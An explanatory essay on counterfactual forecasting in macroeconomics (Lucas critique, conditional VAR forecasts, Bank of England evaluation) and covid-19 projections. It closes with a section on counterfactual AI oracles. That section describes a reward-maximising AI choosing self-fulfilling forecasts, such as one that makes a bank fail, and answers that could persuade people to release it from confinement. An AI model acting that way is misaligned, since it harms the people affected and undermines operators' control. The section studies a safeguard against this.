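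Lucas's other examples include a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms believed every change was permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is temporary, and a firm that expects it to end has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes often but never lasts could raise the amount of equipment firms want about seven times as much as a permanent one. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one could raise it about 4.5 times as much as a permanent one. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.

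Lucas accepted that the models could forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting the equations after recent errors, which works regardless of what caused the errors. But accurate short-term forecasts are not evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. He concluded that economists can predict those effects only when the policy follows a rule that people understand.

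### Three kinds of forecast

| Forecast | Interest rates | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Respond to the economy as they usually have | How fast will the economy probably grow? |
| Conditional on a path | Follow a stated path, such as 4% for two years | What tends to happen when rates follow this path? |
| New policy rule | Follow a different rule that people know about | What would inflation be if the central bank reacted to it more strongly? |

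An unconditional forecast is like a patient's risk under current care, and a forecast for a new policy rule is a prediction under intervention. A conditional forecast is easy to mistake for a prediction under intervention.

Waggoner and Zha (1999), in *Conditional Forecasts In Dynamic Multivariate Models*, set out how to compute conditional forecasts and their margins of error. They use a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts each economic variable from recent values of all of them. Its forecast is the path the economy would take without further shocks, plus the effects of any future shocks. To make the interest rate follow a chosen path, the future shocks $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

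$$R'\varepsilon=r$$

where $r$ is the gap between the chosen path and the no-shock forecast, and $R$ contains each shock's effect on the interest rate. Many combinations of shocks satisfy this. If the shocks are independent and equally variable, their average across all these combinations is

$$E[\varepsilon\mid R'\varepsilon=r]=R(R'R)^{-1}r$$

which is also the combination with the smallest sum of squares. The economist then simulates other combinations around this average to show the uncertainty. If the condition is a range of interest rates, the economist can simulate many futures and keep only those in which rates stay within it.

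Selecting futures with low rates is different from imposing low rates. Suppose only two kinds of shock affect the interest rate, and they are equally variable. A demand shock raises growth by one point and leads the central bank to raise the rate by one point. A policy shock is a one-point rise in the rate that the economy does not call for, and it lowers growth by half a point. The forecaster wants to know about growth if the rate is one point lower than expected:

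| | Demand shock | Policy shock | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select futures with the lower rate | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 points |
| Impose the lower rate | 0 | −1 | +0.5 points |

The conditional forecast shows weaker growth because weak demand is one of the usual reasons for low rates. Demand is a confounder, and a central bank that mistook the conditional forecast for the effect of a rate cut would conclude that cuts harm growth.

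Waggoner and Zha's 1998 working paper proves that, in a standard VAR, a forecast conditional on a rate path is the same however the economist divides the shocks into demand, policy and other causes. The forecaster therefore needs no theory of those causes, but the forecast cannot isolate the effect of policy. To impose a policy shock, the economist must first identify which movements in the rate came from policy rather than from demand or other causes.

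The working paper also forecasts the American economy for 1981–84 using data up to 1980 and the interest rates that the Federal Reserve later set. With the model's coefficients fixed at their best estimates, the forecasts missed inflation and unemployment by a wide margin. When Waggoner and Zha allowed for uncertainty in the coefficients, most outcomes fell within or close to the 68% ranges. These forecasts cover only the rates the Federal Reserve actually set, so they do not test what would have happened if rates had been lower.

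### Modelling the decisions themselves

Many economists responded to Lucas by building structural models, which start from households' preferences and firms' technology and derive the decisions both would make under each policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* used an early method, which changed two existing American models so that expectations respond to policy, then simulated different rates of money growth. In the inflation example, a model of this kind would correctly predict no lasting gain from 6% inflation.

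But the parameters held fixed in a structural model may also change with policy. Suppose that, in a model, firms review their prices once a year. Real firms might do so at 2% inflation, but at 20% they would probably review them more often. Firms choose how often to review prices, so Lucas's argument applies to that choice too.

In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's critique applies to his own approach. Modellers usually change the policy rule once and assume that people neither expected the change nor expect another, but people who form expectations sensibly would know that governments sometimes change policy.

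Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, report that Christopher Sims made the same objection. Sims also suggested reading the Lucas critique as a warning that the economy may respond differently to unusual policies. On this reading, past data already reflect how people respond to ordinary policy changes. A reduced-form model, which describes patterns in the data without modelling the decisions behind them, may therefore be adequate unless a policy is unusual enough to change what people believe.

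### How unusual is too unusual?

Leeper and Zha tried to find that limit. In their theoretical model, policy can switch between a regime of slow money growth and one of fast money growth. People can't see which regime is in force, so they infer it from recent money growth. An intervention has *direct effects*, which occur even if people think the regime is unchanged, and *expectations-formation effects*, which occur when people change their beliefs about the regime. A VAR predicts only the direct effects.

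They call an intervention *modest* if its direct effects are within the normal range for policy shocks. The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\,\tilde\varepsilon_{T+K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}}$$

where $T$ is the current month, $K$ is the number of months ahead, $C_s$ is the effect of a typical policy shock after $s$ months, and each $\tilde\varepsilon$ is a planned shock, measured in standard deviations. A value near 2 or beyond, in either direction, is a warning.

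A run of small shocks can fail this test. Suppose every shock has the same permanent effect on prices, and the central bank plans a shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The planned shocks add up to 32 standard deviations. If the 48 shocks were random, they would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of their total would be about 7 times that of a single shock. $Z$ is therefore about 32/7, or 4.6.

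Leeper and Zha simulated a similar run of shocks in an economy with two regimes, in which money grew by about 3% and 13% a year. People began 98% sure that the slow-growth regime was in force, but after four years they were only 4% sure. By then, the change in beliefs had cancelled nearly all of the policy's direct effect on output. When the same total came as four huge monthly shocks, people soon returned to their old belief, and the effect on output had almost disappeared after four years. When the two regimes were closer together, as in American data, even the four-year run barely changed beliefs. A high $Z$ therefore does not prove that the VAR's forecast is wrong.

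They then applied the test to choices that the Fed might have considered in autumn 1990, when its interest rate was 8.20%:

| Policy | $Z$ for output | $Z$ for prices | $Z$ for unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate at 8.20% for four years | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Raise it to 8.70% in October and 8.95% from November to January, then respond as usual | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |

The Fed would normally have cut the rate as the economy weakened, so keeping it constant would have meant departing further and further from its usual behaviour. Central banks have often assumed a constant rate in their forecasts. Leeper and Zha give the Bank of England's forecasts in 2000 as an example.

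Compared with the rates the Fed actually set, the modest four-month rise increased the predicted chance that the economy would shrink in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the predicted chance of inflation below 5.5% in 1993 from 46% to 66%.

The test covers only the central bank's actions, because people in the model learn from money growth and not from speeches. A bank that announced a new inflation target might change expectations before it did anything unusual.

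### Building a new rule from past surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that economists can predict the effects of some new policy rules without a full structural model. To do this, economists need to know the effects of past policy surprises, including *news shocks*, which change the interest rates people expect in the future. The main assumption is that people respond to the path of rates they expect, whether it comes from a rule or a one-off departure from one. Economists can then combine surprises, all announced today, to match the path that the new rule would produce.

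Suppose an oil shock raises inflation for two years. The central bank normally raises rates by one point for each point of extra inflation, and we want to know what would happen if it raised them by two. The numbers are invented, and all are in percentage points relative to normal:

| | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Rate, year 1 | Rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
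| Effect of a surprise rise this year | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect of news today of a rise next year | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Oil shock under the new rule | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

Let $a$ be the size of the surprise rise and $b$ the size of the rise announced for next year. The new rule requires the rate to be twice inflation in both years:

$$3+a=2\,(3-0.5a-0.5b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2+b=2\,(2-0.5b)$$

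The solution is $a=b=1$, and adding both surprises to the first row gives the last row.

An earlier method by Sims and Zha uses only one kind of surprise and applies a new one each year. In this example, it would put first-year inflation at 2.25 points instead of 2. The rate would still be twice inflation in both years, but people in the first year would not expect the second rise, so it could not yet affect their decisions.

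McKay and Wolf's result requires the economy to respond in proportion to the size of a shock, so it suits changes in how a central bank responds to booms and recessions, but not a change in its inflation target. It can also fail if people use policy to infer something they can't see, as Lucas's sellers do with prices. The result therefore doesn't cover the move from 2% to 6% inflation in Lucas's kind of economy.

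In principle, an economist needs a separate news shock for every future date. McKay and Wolf had only two published series of American policy surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. For each new rule, they chose the mix of the two that came closest and reported the remaining gap. For a shock to investment technology, they could closely match a rule that targets total spending (nominal GDP). They could not match a rule that keeps the interest rate constant, because rates still fell too much under the closest mix.

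They also extended the method to find the best policy for a stated goal. For a central bank that gives equal weight to output and average inflation, the best policy they could construct differed little from what the Fed had done. They say later work by Barnichon and Mesters considers a more general setting.

Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, call the theory elegant but doubt that economists can apply it. They argue that with news shocks, there are more shocks than observed variables, so economists cannot estimate the effect of each one from the data. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes those effects are known. McKay and Wolf estimate them using series of surprises that other researchers constructed, so their results depend on how well those series isolate policy.

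### Judging a forecast when rates take another path

The Bank of England's main published forecasts assume that its interest rate, Bank Rate, will follow the path financial markets expect (Bank of England, *Forecast Evaluation Report*, 2026). This path is not the rate-setting committee's plan. In February 2026, one member thought the market path looked too tight, and another wanted to cut rates faster than it implied, according to Newsquawk's *BoE holds rates at 3.75 as expected*.

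In its February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank of England expected inflation to return to around the 2% target from April. Bank Rate was 3.75%, and remarks by members of the Monetary Policy Committee suggest that markets expected it to fall. War in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and in April the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In its November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank put September inflation at 3.5% and announced a rise in Bank Rate to 4%.

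Energy prices pushed up inflation, and the committee responded by raising the rate above the path the forecast had assumed. The higher rate does not explain why inflation exceeded the forecast, since higher rates tend to reduce inflation.

To judge such a forecast, an evaluator can split its error into two parts:

$$y-\hat y_{\text{assumed}}=\big(\hat y_{\text{actual}}-\hat y_{\text{assumed}}\big)+\big(y-\hat y_{\text{actual}}\big)$$

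Here $y$ is the outcome, $\hat y_{\text{assumed}}$ is the published forecast, and $\hat y_{\text{actual}}$ is what the same models would have predicted with the interest rates that occurred. Suppose a bank forecasts 2% inflation and the actual figure is 3.5%, but interest rates were one percentage point higher than it assumed. If its models imply that the higher rates lower inflation by 0.3 points, the forecast using actual rates would have been 1.7%. The remaining error is 1.8 points, larger than the original 1.5, because the higher rates had offset part of the error.

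*Central reservations*, a speech by Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, describes how Bank staff made a calculation of this kind for late 2022, when British inflation peaked. They took the differences between the actual and assumed paths of market interest rates, the exchange rate, energy prices and fiscal policy, and ran them through the models behind the August 2021 forecast.

When central bank staff calculate how much of a forecast error came from the assumed interest-rate path, they rely on the models they are trying to judge. If the models exaggerate the effect of interest rates, the staff will attribute too much or too little of the error to the assumed path. They also need the effect of the rate itself, not the usual association between rates and inflation. Central banks often raise rates because inflation is rising, so that association could make it look as if raising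 rates causes inflation.

If a central bank can't publish the interest rate path it expects to follow, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends an unconditional forecast over one that assumes a doubtful path. In an unconditional forecast, the model predicts interest rates along with everything else. Such a forecast is easier to compare with actual outcomes, but it doesn't show the committee what would happen if it kept the rate at 4%. The paper also finds that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts clearly beat simple statistical benchmarks and were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, despite large errors in recent years.

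## What do projections of an epidemic without countermeasures predict?

In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London projected that covid-19 would kill about half a million people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow it. This figure is an untreated risk for a whole population. The modellers had no past records to estimate it from, because the virus was new and most countries reacted within weeks, so they calculated it from a theory of how infections spread.

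### The simplest epidemic

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which dates from 1927, divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered and are immune. If $s$, $i$ and $r$ are the shares of the population in each group, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta si,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta si-\gamma i,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\gamma i$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone else is susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery. Infected people stay infectious for $1/\gamma$ days on average, so at the start each of them infects $\beta/\gamma$ others. Epidemiologists call this ratio the basic reproduction number, $R_0$.

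Dividing the first equation by the third gives $ds/dr=-R_0s$. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is $s=e^{-R_0r}$. The epidemic ends when nobody is infected any more. If $z$ is the share of people who caught the disease, then $r=z$ and $s=1-z$ at that point, and so

$$1-z=e^{-R_0z}$$

For $R_0=2.4$, this gives $z\approx0.88$. Infections start to fall once 58% of people have caught the disease, because each case then infects fewer than one other person. But many people are infected at that point, and the infections they pass on bring the total to 88%.

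The SIR model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose instead that half the population has three times as many contacts as the other half, and $R_0$ is still 2.4. The epidemic then infects 90% of the sociable half and 54% of the rest, or 72% overall. Sociable people drive the early spread, but they also become immune first, and the people who are still susceptible pass the virus on less. Households have a similar effect, because an infected person soon has no one left at home to infect.

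### Half a million deaths

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used a much more detailed model, adapted from earlier work on pandemic flu. It simulates individuals in households, schools and workplaces, with about a third of infections at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere. They assumed an $R_0$ of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and an average of 6.5 days between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people in Great Britain would die.

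The model predicted that, without countermeasures, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Most of the British figure comes from multiplying the population of 65 million by the 81% infected and the 0.9% of infected people who die, which gives about 470,000. The British figure is not very sensitive to $R_0$. It was 410,000 with an $R_0$ of 2.0 and 550,000 with an $R_0$ of 2.6.

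Ferguson and colleagues' projection of 510,000 deaths without countermeasures was not simply a worst case, because it left out the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals could not cope. They expected demand for intensive care to peak at more than 30 times the supply. With isolation of cases, household quarantine and social distancing for the over-70s, they still projected about 250,000 deaths. They concluded that Britain had to suppress the epidemic by keeping each case from infecting more than one other person, on average, until a vaccine arrived.

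The modellers later released files that reproduce the report's main British tables (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*). The files let others confirm the calculations, but not the assumptions behind them.

### No orders, or no reaction?

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that the government did nothing and that nobody changed their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called this "unlikely", and thought it "highly likely that there would be significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" even without government orders. People often leave out the second assumption and describe the figure as the death toll if the government had done nothing.

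The SIR model shows how much this matters. Suppose people would cut their contacts by a quarter on their own, and that government orders would bring the cut to a half, in both cases for the whole epidemic. With $R_0=2.4$ and a fatality rate of 0.9%, the results are:

| | Reproduction number at the start | Share infected | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes behaviour | 2.4 | 88% | 7,900 |
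| No orders, but people react | 1.8 | 73% | 6,600 |
| Orders | 1.2 | 31% | 2,800 |

The orders prevent 3,800 deaths per million, but a comparison with the first row would wrongly give 5,100. Subtracting Britain's recorded deaths from 510,000 makes the same mistake.

"No countermeasures" is therefore vague in the same way as "no treatment", and no real population would behave for long as Report 9 assumes. Predicting the second row requires a model of how people respond to news of deaths around them. That response may differ between countries and may depend on what the government says. Lucas found a similar difficulty in economic models.

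Projections of this kind can also prompt action that keeps them from coming true. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The projection assumed no further intervention and no change in how communities behaved. By the end of the epidemic, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had together reported about 28,600 cases.

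The CDC had also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by the same January date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in other places where they were less likely to infect people. Events came closer to that scenario, but this does not show that the higher projection correctly predicted what would have happened without a response. Foreign aid, safer burials and frightened communities could all have slowed the spread, but the projection could also have been too high from the start. Small errors grow quickly in such calculations. If cases double every 20 days, they multiply by 64 in 120 days, compared with only 16 if they double every 30 days.

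### Why not use the methods from medicine?

Medical researchers estimate untreated risk from the outcomes of untreated people. With an infectious disease, those outcomes also depend on what everyone else did, which statisticians call *interference*. Each person $j$ then has a potential outcome for every combination of actions in the population, $Y_j(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, instead of one outcome with treatment and one without.

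Suppose a random 40% of people receive a perfect vaccine before an epidemic with an $R_0$ of 2.4. In the SIR model, 54% of the unvaccinated then catch the disease. Because the vaccine was assigned at random, exchangeability and positivity hold, and inverse probability weighting gives a 54% risk without vaccination. That estimate is correct only for one person who goes unvaccinated while 40% of the population is vaccinated. If nobody had been vaccinated, the risk would have been 88%.

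Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing countries or regions, but then they have few places to compare and no untreated group. Nearly every European country acted in the same month, while its people were also reading the news from Italy. The review *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* lists other obstacles. Governments introduced measures in response to rising cases, which makes the state of the epidemic a confounder. They also combined and enforced measures differently, so "lockdown" was not a single treatment. Researchers could not randomly assign people to most of the measures.

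### How many deaths did Europe avoid?

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from recorded deaths in 11 countries to the infections that had caused them. In simplified form, their model was

$$i_t=R_t\sum_{s<t}i_s\,g_{t-s},\qquad R_t=R_0\exp\Big(-\sum_k\alpha_kI_{k,t}\Big)$$

Here $i_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, and $g_{t-s}$ is the share of transmission that happens $t-s$ days after a person is infected. $R_t$ is the reproduction number on day $t$. $I_{k,t}$ is 1 if measure $k$ is in force and 0 if not, and $\alpha_k$ is the size of its effect. The five measures were advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. The researchers linked infections to deaths by assuming a fatality rate and a typical delay between infection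 and death.

They estimated that lockdown cut the reproduction number by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). They then simulated the epidemic again with $R_t$ held at its starting value, about 3.8 on average. This simulation produced 3.1 million more deaths up to 4 May (2.8 to 3.5 million), a difference they attributed to all the measures together.

That is about 0.8% of the 11 countries' population. Since the virus killed roughly 1% of those it infected, the simulated epidemic must have infected most people by the end of April. Flaxman and colleagues called this scenario "illustrative only" and wrote that the reproduction number would have fallen even without government action, so the scenario overestimates deaths in that respect. Like Ferguson and colleagues, they left out the deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. The interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million doesn't account for either problem.

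The number was sometimes cited without the caveat. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Much of the scientific dispute was about a different result, the claim that lockdown in particular had brought transmission down. Five measures that each cut the reproduction number by 28% have the same total effect as one that cuts it by 81%. When the measures come within days of each other and deaths follow weeks later, these cases can barely be distinguished from death records, so the result depends on the model. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* explains that Flaxman and colleagues allowed the reproduction number to change only on the day a measure began, and that their statistical assumptions favoured a few large changes over several small ones.

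The problem appeared in Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues had let the effect of the last measure vary from country to country. When critics reran the published code, the estimated effect of Sweden's ban on public events was a 71% cut in the reproduction number, although the same ban had almost no estimated effect in the other ten countries. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. The date chosen for the ban could change which measure came last, and therefore which one was assigned most of the reduction.

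Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared this model with another from the Imperial team, in which the reproduction number follows people's movements as recorded by Google. The two models matched the daily deaths about equally well by eye but gave very different reproduction numbers at the time of lockdown:

| Country | Lockdown model, day before lockdown | Mobility model, at lockdown | Mobility model with data to July |
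|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| UK | 3.39 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 4.83 | 1.43 |

In the mobility model, the reproduction number was already below 1 in four of the ten countries when lockdown began. This model also scored better on standard measures of fit. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated", though they did not say that it had no effect.

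The mobility model's better fit does not show what caused the fall. Its estimate for Belgium was also unstable, dropping from 4.83 to 1.43 when the researchers added two more months of data. People may also have stayed at home because of earlier government measures, so a fall before lockdown was not necessarily voluntary. When Chin and colleagues put mobility and the measures into one model, lockdown had no statistically significant effect in the data to May, but it did in the data to July. Mobility is a mediator, because lockdown works largely by keeping people at home, so including it in the model hides part of lockdown's effect. Chin and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from the combined model.

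They also described the 3.1 million as deaths avoided "due to lockdown", but Flaxman and colleagues had credited all the measures. If the events ban prevented more of these deaths and lockdown fewer, the total could stay the same. The total depends mainly on what would have happened without the measures, which neither model estimates.

Colombo and colleagues changed that part of the calculation by letting people differ in their contacts or susceptibility, and estimated that the measures had saved 132,400 lives, according to *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper that argues against lockdowns. Such differences make an unchecked epidemic smaller, as in the example with two halves of a population. But a reduction by a factor of 23 is hard to reconcile with the large second waves of autumn 2020, which showed that most people were still susceptible.

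The Imperial team defended its approach in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They acknowledged that the effects of measures introduced in quick succession are confounded, but wrote that the later course of the epidemic had borne out their estimates. Flaxman answered a different critical study in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, saying that by then anyone could see the effect of second and third lockdowns in the data, for example in Ireland. This is good evidence that infections fall when people stay apart, but weaker evidence about how far they would have stayed apart without an order. The post itself argues that the effect of a lockdown can only be defined by comparison with some alternative.

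### A week earlier

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took pages of Report 9 into evidence as *Extract of a report by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* (2023). Its findings on government decisions, published in November 2025, relied on a narrower counterfactual. They cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

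This comparison is easier to defend than one with an unchecked epidemic, because both alternatives include a lockdown and the country experienced one of them. The result still depends on how fast infections were growing in the extra week. Locking down seven days earlier roughly halves the deaths that follow if infections double every seven days, and cuts them by about three-quarters if infections double every three and a half days.

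Researchers disagree about how infections changed during that week. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that infections kept rising until the eve of lockdown, whereas *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* points to an earlier peak in the infections that proved fatal. An earlier peak would probably make the benefit smaller. The estimate of that benefit also assumes that people would have obeyed the order as closely on 16 March, when fewer people had died.

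### What can data check?

Early in an epidemic, before people react, modellers can compare the predicted growth in cases with the recorded growth. Changes in testing can distort the records, and even a perfect match leaves the final size uncertain. If infections grow at a rate $\rho$ per day, the first equation in Flaxman and colleagues' model implies

$$1=R_0\sum_{u\ge1}g_u\,e^{-\rho u}$$

where $u$ is the number of days since infection. Suppose infections double every five days and the average gap between one infection and the next is 6.5 days. If the gap is always exactly 6.5 days, $R_0$ is about 2.5. If it varies as in the SIR model, $R_0$ is 1.9. The early data look the same in both cases, but the simple model predicts that 89% of people will catch the disease in the first and 77% in the second.

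Researchers can also compare places that acted at different times. Suppose the daily growth in cases falls from 20% to 5% in a state that issues a stay-at-home order, and from 20% to 12% over the same days in a state that does not. A before-and-after comparison puts the order's effect at 15 percentage points. A *difference-in-differences* analysis subtracts the eight-point fall in the other state, which leaves seven. This estimate is right if, without the order, growth would have fallen by the same amount in both states, and the order in one did not affect infections in the other.

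*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tried three types of method on American data. The methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of government measures, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily.

Comparison groups can mislead too. The study Flaxman answered in the blog post compared eight countries that had stricter measures with Sweden and South Korea, and found no clear extra benefit from the stricter measures. His colleague Bhatt objected that the study relied on case counts, even though South Korea had tested widely from the start while Britain at first tested mainly in hospitals. Flaxman added that failing to find an effect in noisy data does not show that there is none.

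In *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021) asked what would have happened if each country had adopted the others' policies. These are at least policies that real populations lived under, though Britons might not have responded to Swedish advice as Swedes did.

Another option is to wait and see which assumptions come true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios at a time, such as high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less infectious variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined 14 rounds of these projections from February 2021 to November 2022. A projection can be wrong because the model is bad or because the scenario did not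 happen. To separate these causes, they judged the models only on the scenarios closest to reality, and only until an unexpected variant took over, which left 31% of the weeks projected across all scenarios.

New variants overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. In the remaining weeks, the teams' combined projection performed as follows. The error measure penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome:

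| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the combined 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes within a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The projections were useful, but their ranges were too narrow, especially for single models. They also missed most turning points, identifying only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing. They did well in the first Omicron wave and badly in the Delta wave, even though the scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread.

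The scenario closest to reality gave the best projection in 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that some of the other projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also lacked the data to judge the scenarios about government restrictions. Even a good match with events tests only one scenario, whereas a government choosing a policy needs to know how the outcomes of two would differ. A projection that assumes nobody reacts can be tested this way only for the first few weeks, because after that its assumptions no longer hold anywhere.

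## What do these methods teach about AI predictors meant to ignore their own influence?

People may act on an AI system's forecasts, as they did on epidemic projections, and so change the outcome. Rewarding the system for accuracy then creates a bad incentive. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 95% chance of failing would make depositors withdraw their money and raise the chance to 95%, while a forecast of 20% would leave it at 20%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the average squared error would be about 0.05 for the 95% forecast and 0.16 for the 20% forecast. A system that maximises its accuracy score would therefore publish the 95% forecast, and the bank would probably fail as a result.

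### A forecast that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it from confinement. The paper proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

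After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it doesn't, and the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ the answer and $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

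$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. The negative squared error has this property, because

$$E\big[-(F-o)^2\mid E\big]=-\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)-\big(E[F\mid E]-o\big)^2$$

The best answer is therefore $E[F\mid E]$, the expected outcome when nobody reads the forecast. A hidden answer can't affect $F$, so the oracle, unlike the forecaster in the bank example, can't improve its score by making the world more predictable.

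Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for this company, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. Repeated training on published forecasts would have moved the network towards that figure.

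### From untreated to unread

In medical terms, reading the forecast is the treatment:

| Medicine | AI forecasting |
|---|---|
| Untreated patient | Question whose answer stays hidden |
| Untreated risk | Chance of the event if nobody reads the forecast |
| Risk under current care | Chance of the event with forecasts in use |
| Hold-out set | Answers hidden at random |
| Treatment drop-in | A leak or a second forecast before the outcome |

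Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if the forecast goes unread, but only 10% if people read it, because they take precautions. An operator asks 10,000 questions of this kind and hides 1% of the answers:

| Training data | Outcomes | Expected events | Risk the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read forecasts | 9,900 | 990 | 10% |
| Hidden forecasts | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both together | 10,000 | 1,020 | 10.2% |

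Only the 100 hidden forecasts show what happens when nobody reads the forecast, and with so few, chance could easily put the estimate anywhere from 21% to 39%. They are enough to show that reading a forecast affects the outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a minimum of 31 cases per group for a difference between 30% and 10%, and about twice as many would be enough to detect it reliably. But cutting the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,100 hidden outcomes, and every hundred hidden forecasts means about 20 events that a warning would have prevented.

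The analogy has a limit in medicine, because patients still get treated when nobody reads the forecast. Suppose a hospital asks a counterfactual oracle for the risk that an asthmatic patient will die of pneumonia. The correct answer is low, because doctors would send her to intensive care whether or not anyone read the forecast. The prediction excludes the oracle's own influence but still includes the effect of the doctors' care, so it is not her risk at home. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

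### What the random draw secures

For a single answer, the random draw ensures both exchangeability and positivity. The operator also knows the exact chance that an answer stays hidden, so doesn't need to estimate it.

Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the timing of the draw. If the draw comes after the system has answered, and the system can't predict it, there can be no noticeable difference between the answers used for training and the answers people read. A system that behaves well when its answers are used for training should then also behave well when people read them.

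Operators could easily break this condition. For example, they might refuse to hide answers about an approaching pandemic because too many people would die if they missed a warning. The system would then have no outcomes recorded with its answer hidden for the most important questions, and would have to extrapolate from minor ones. It might also learn that answers to important questions are never hidden. If it can predict that people will read its answer, its expected reward is zero whatever it says, so the scoring rule no longer favors accurate or harmless answers.

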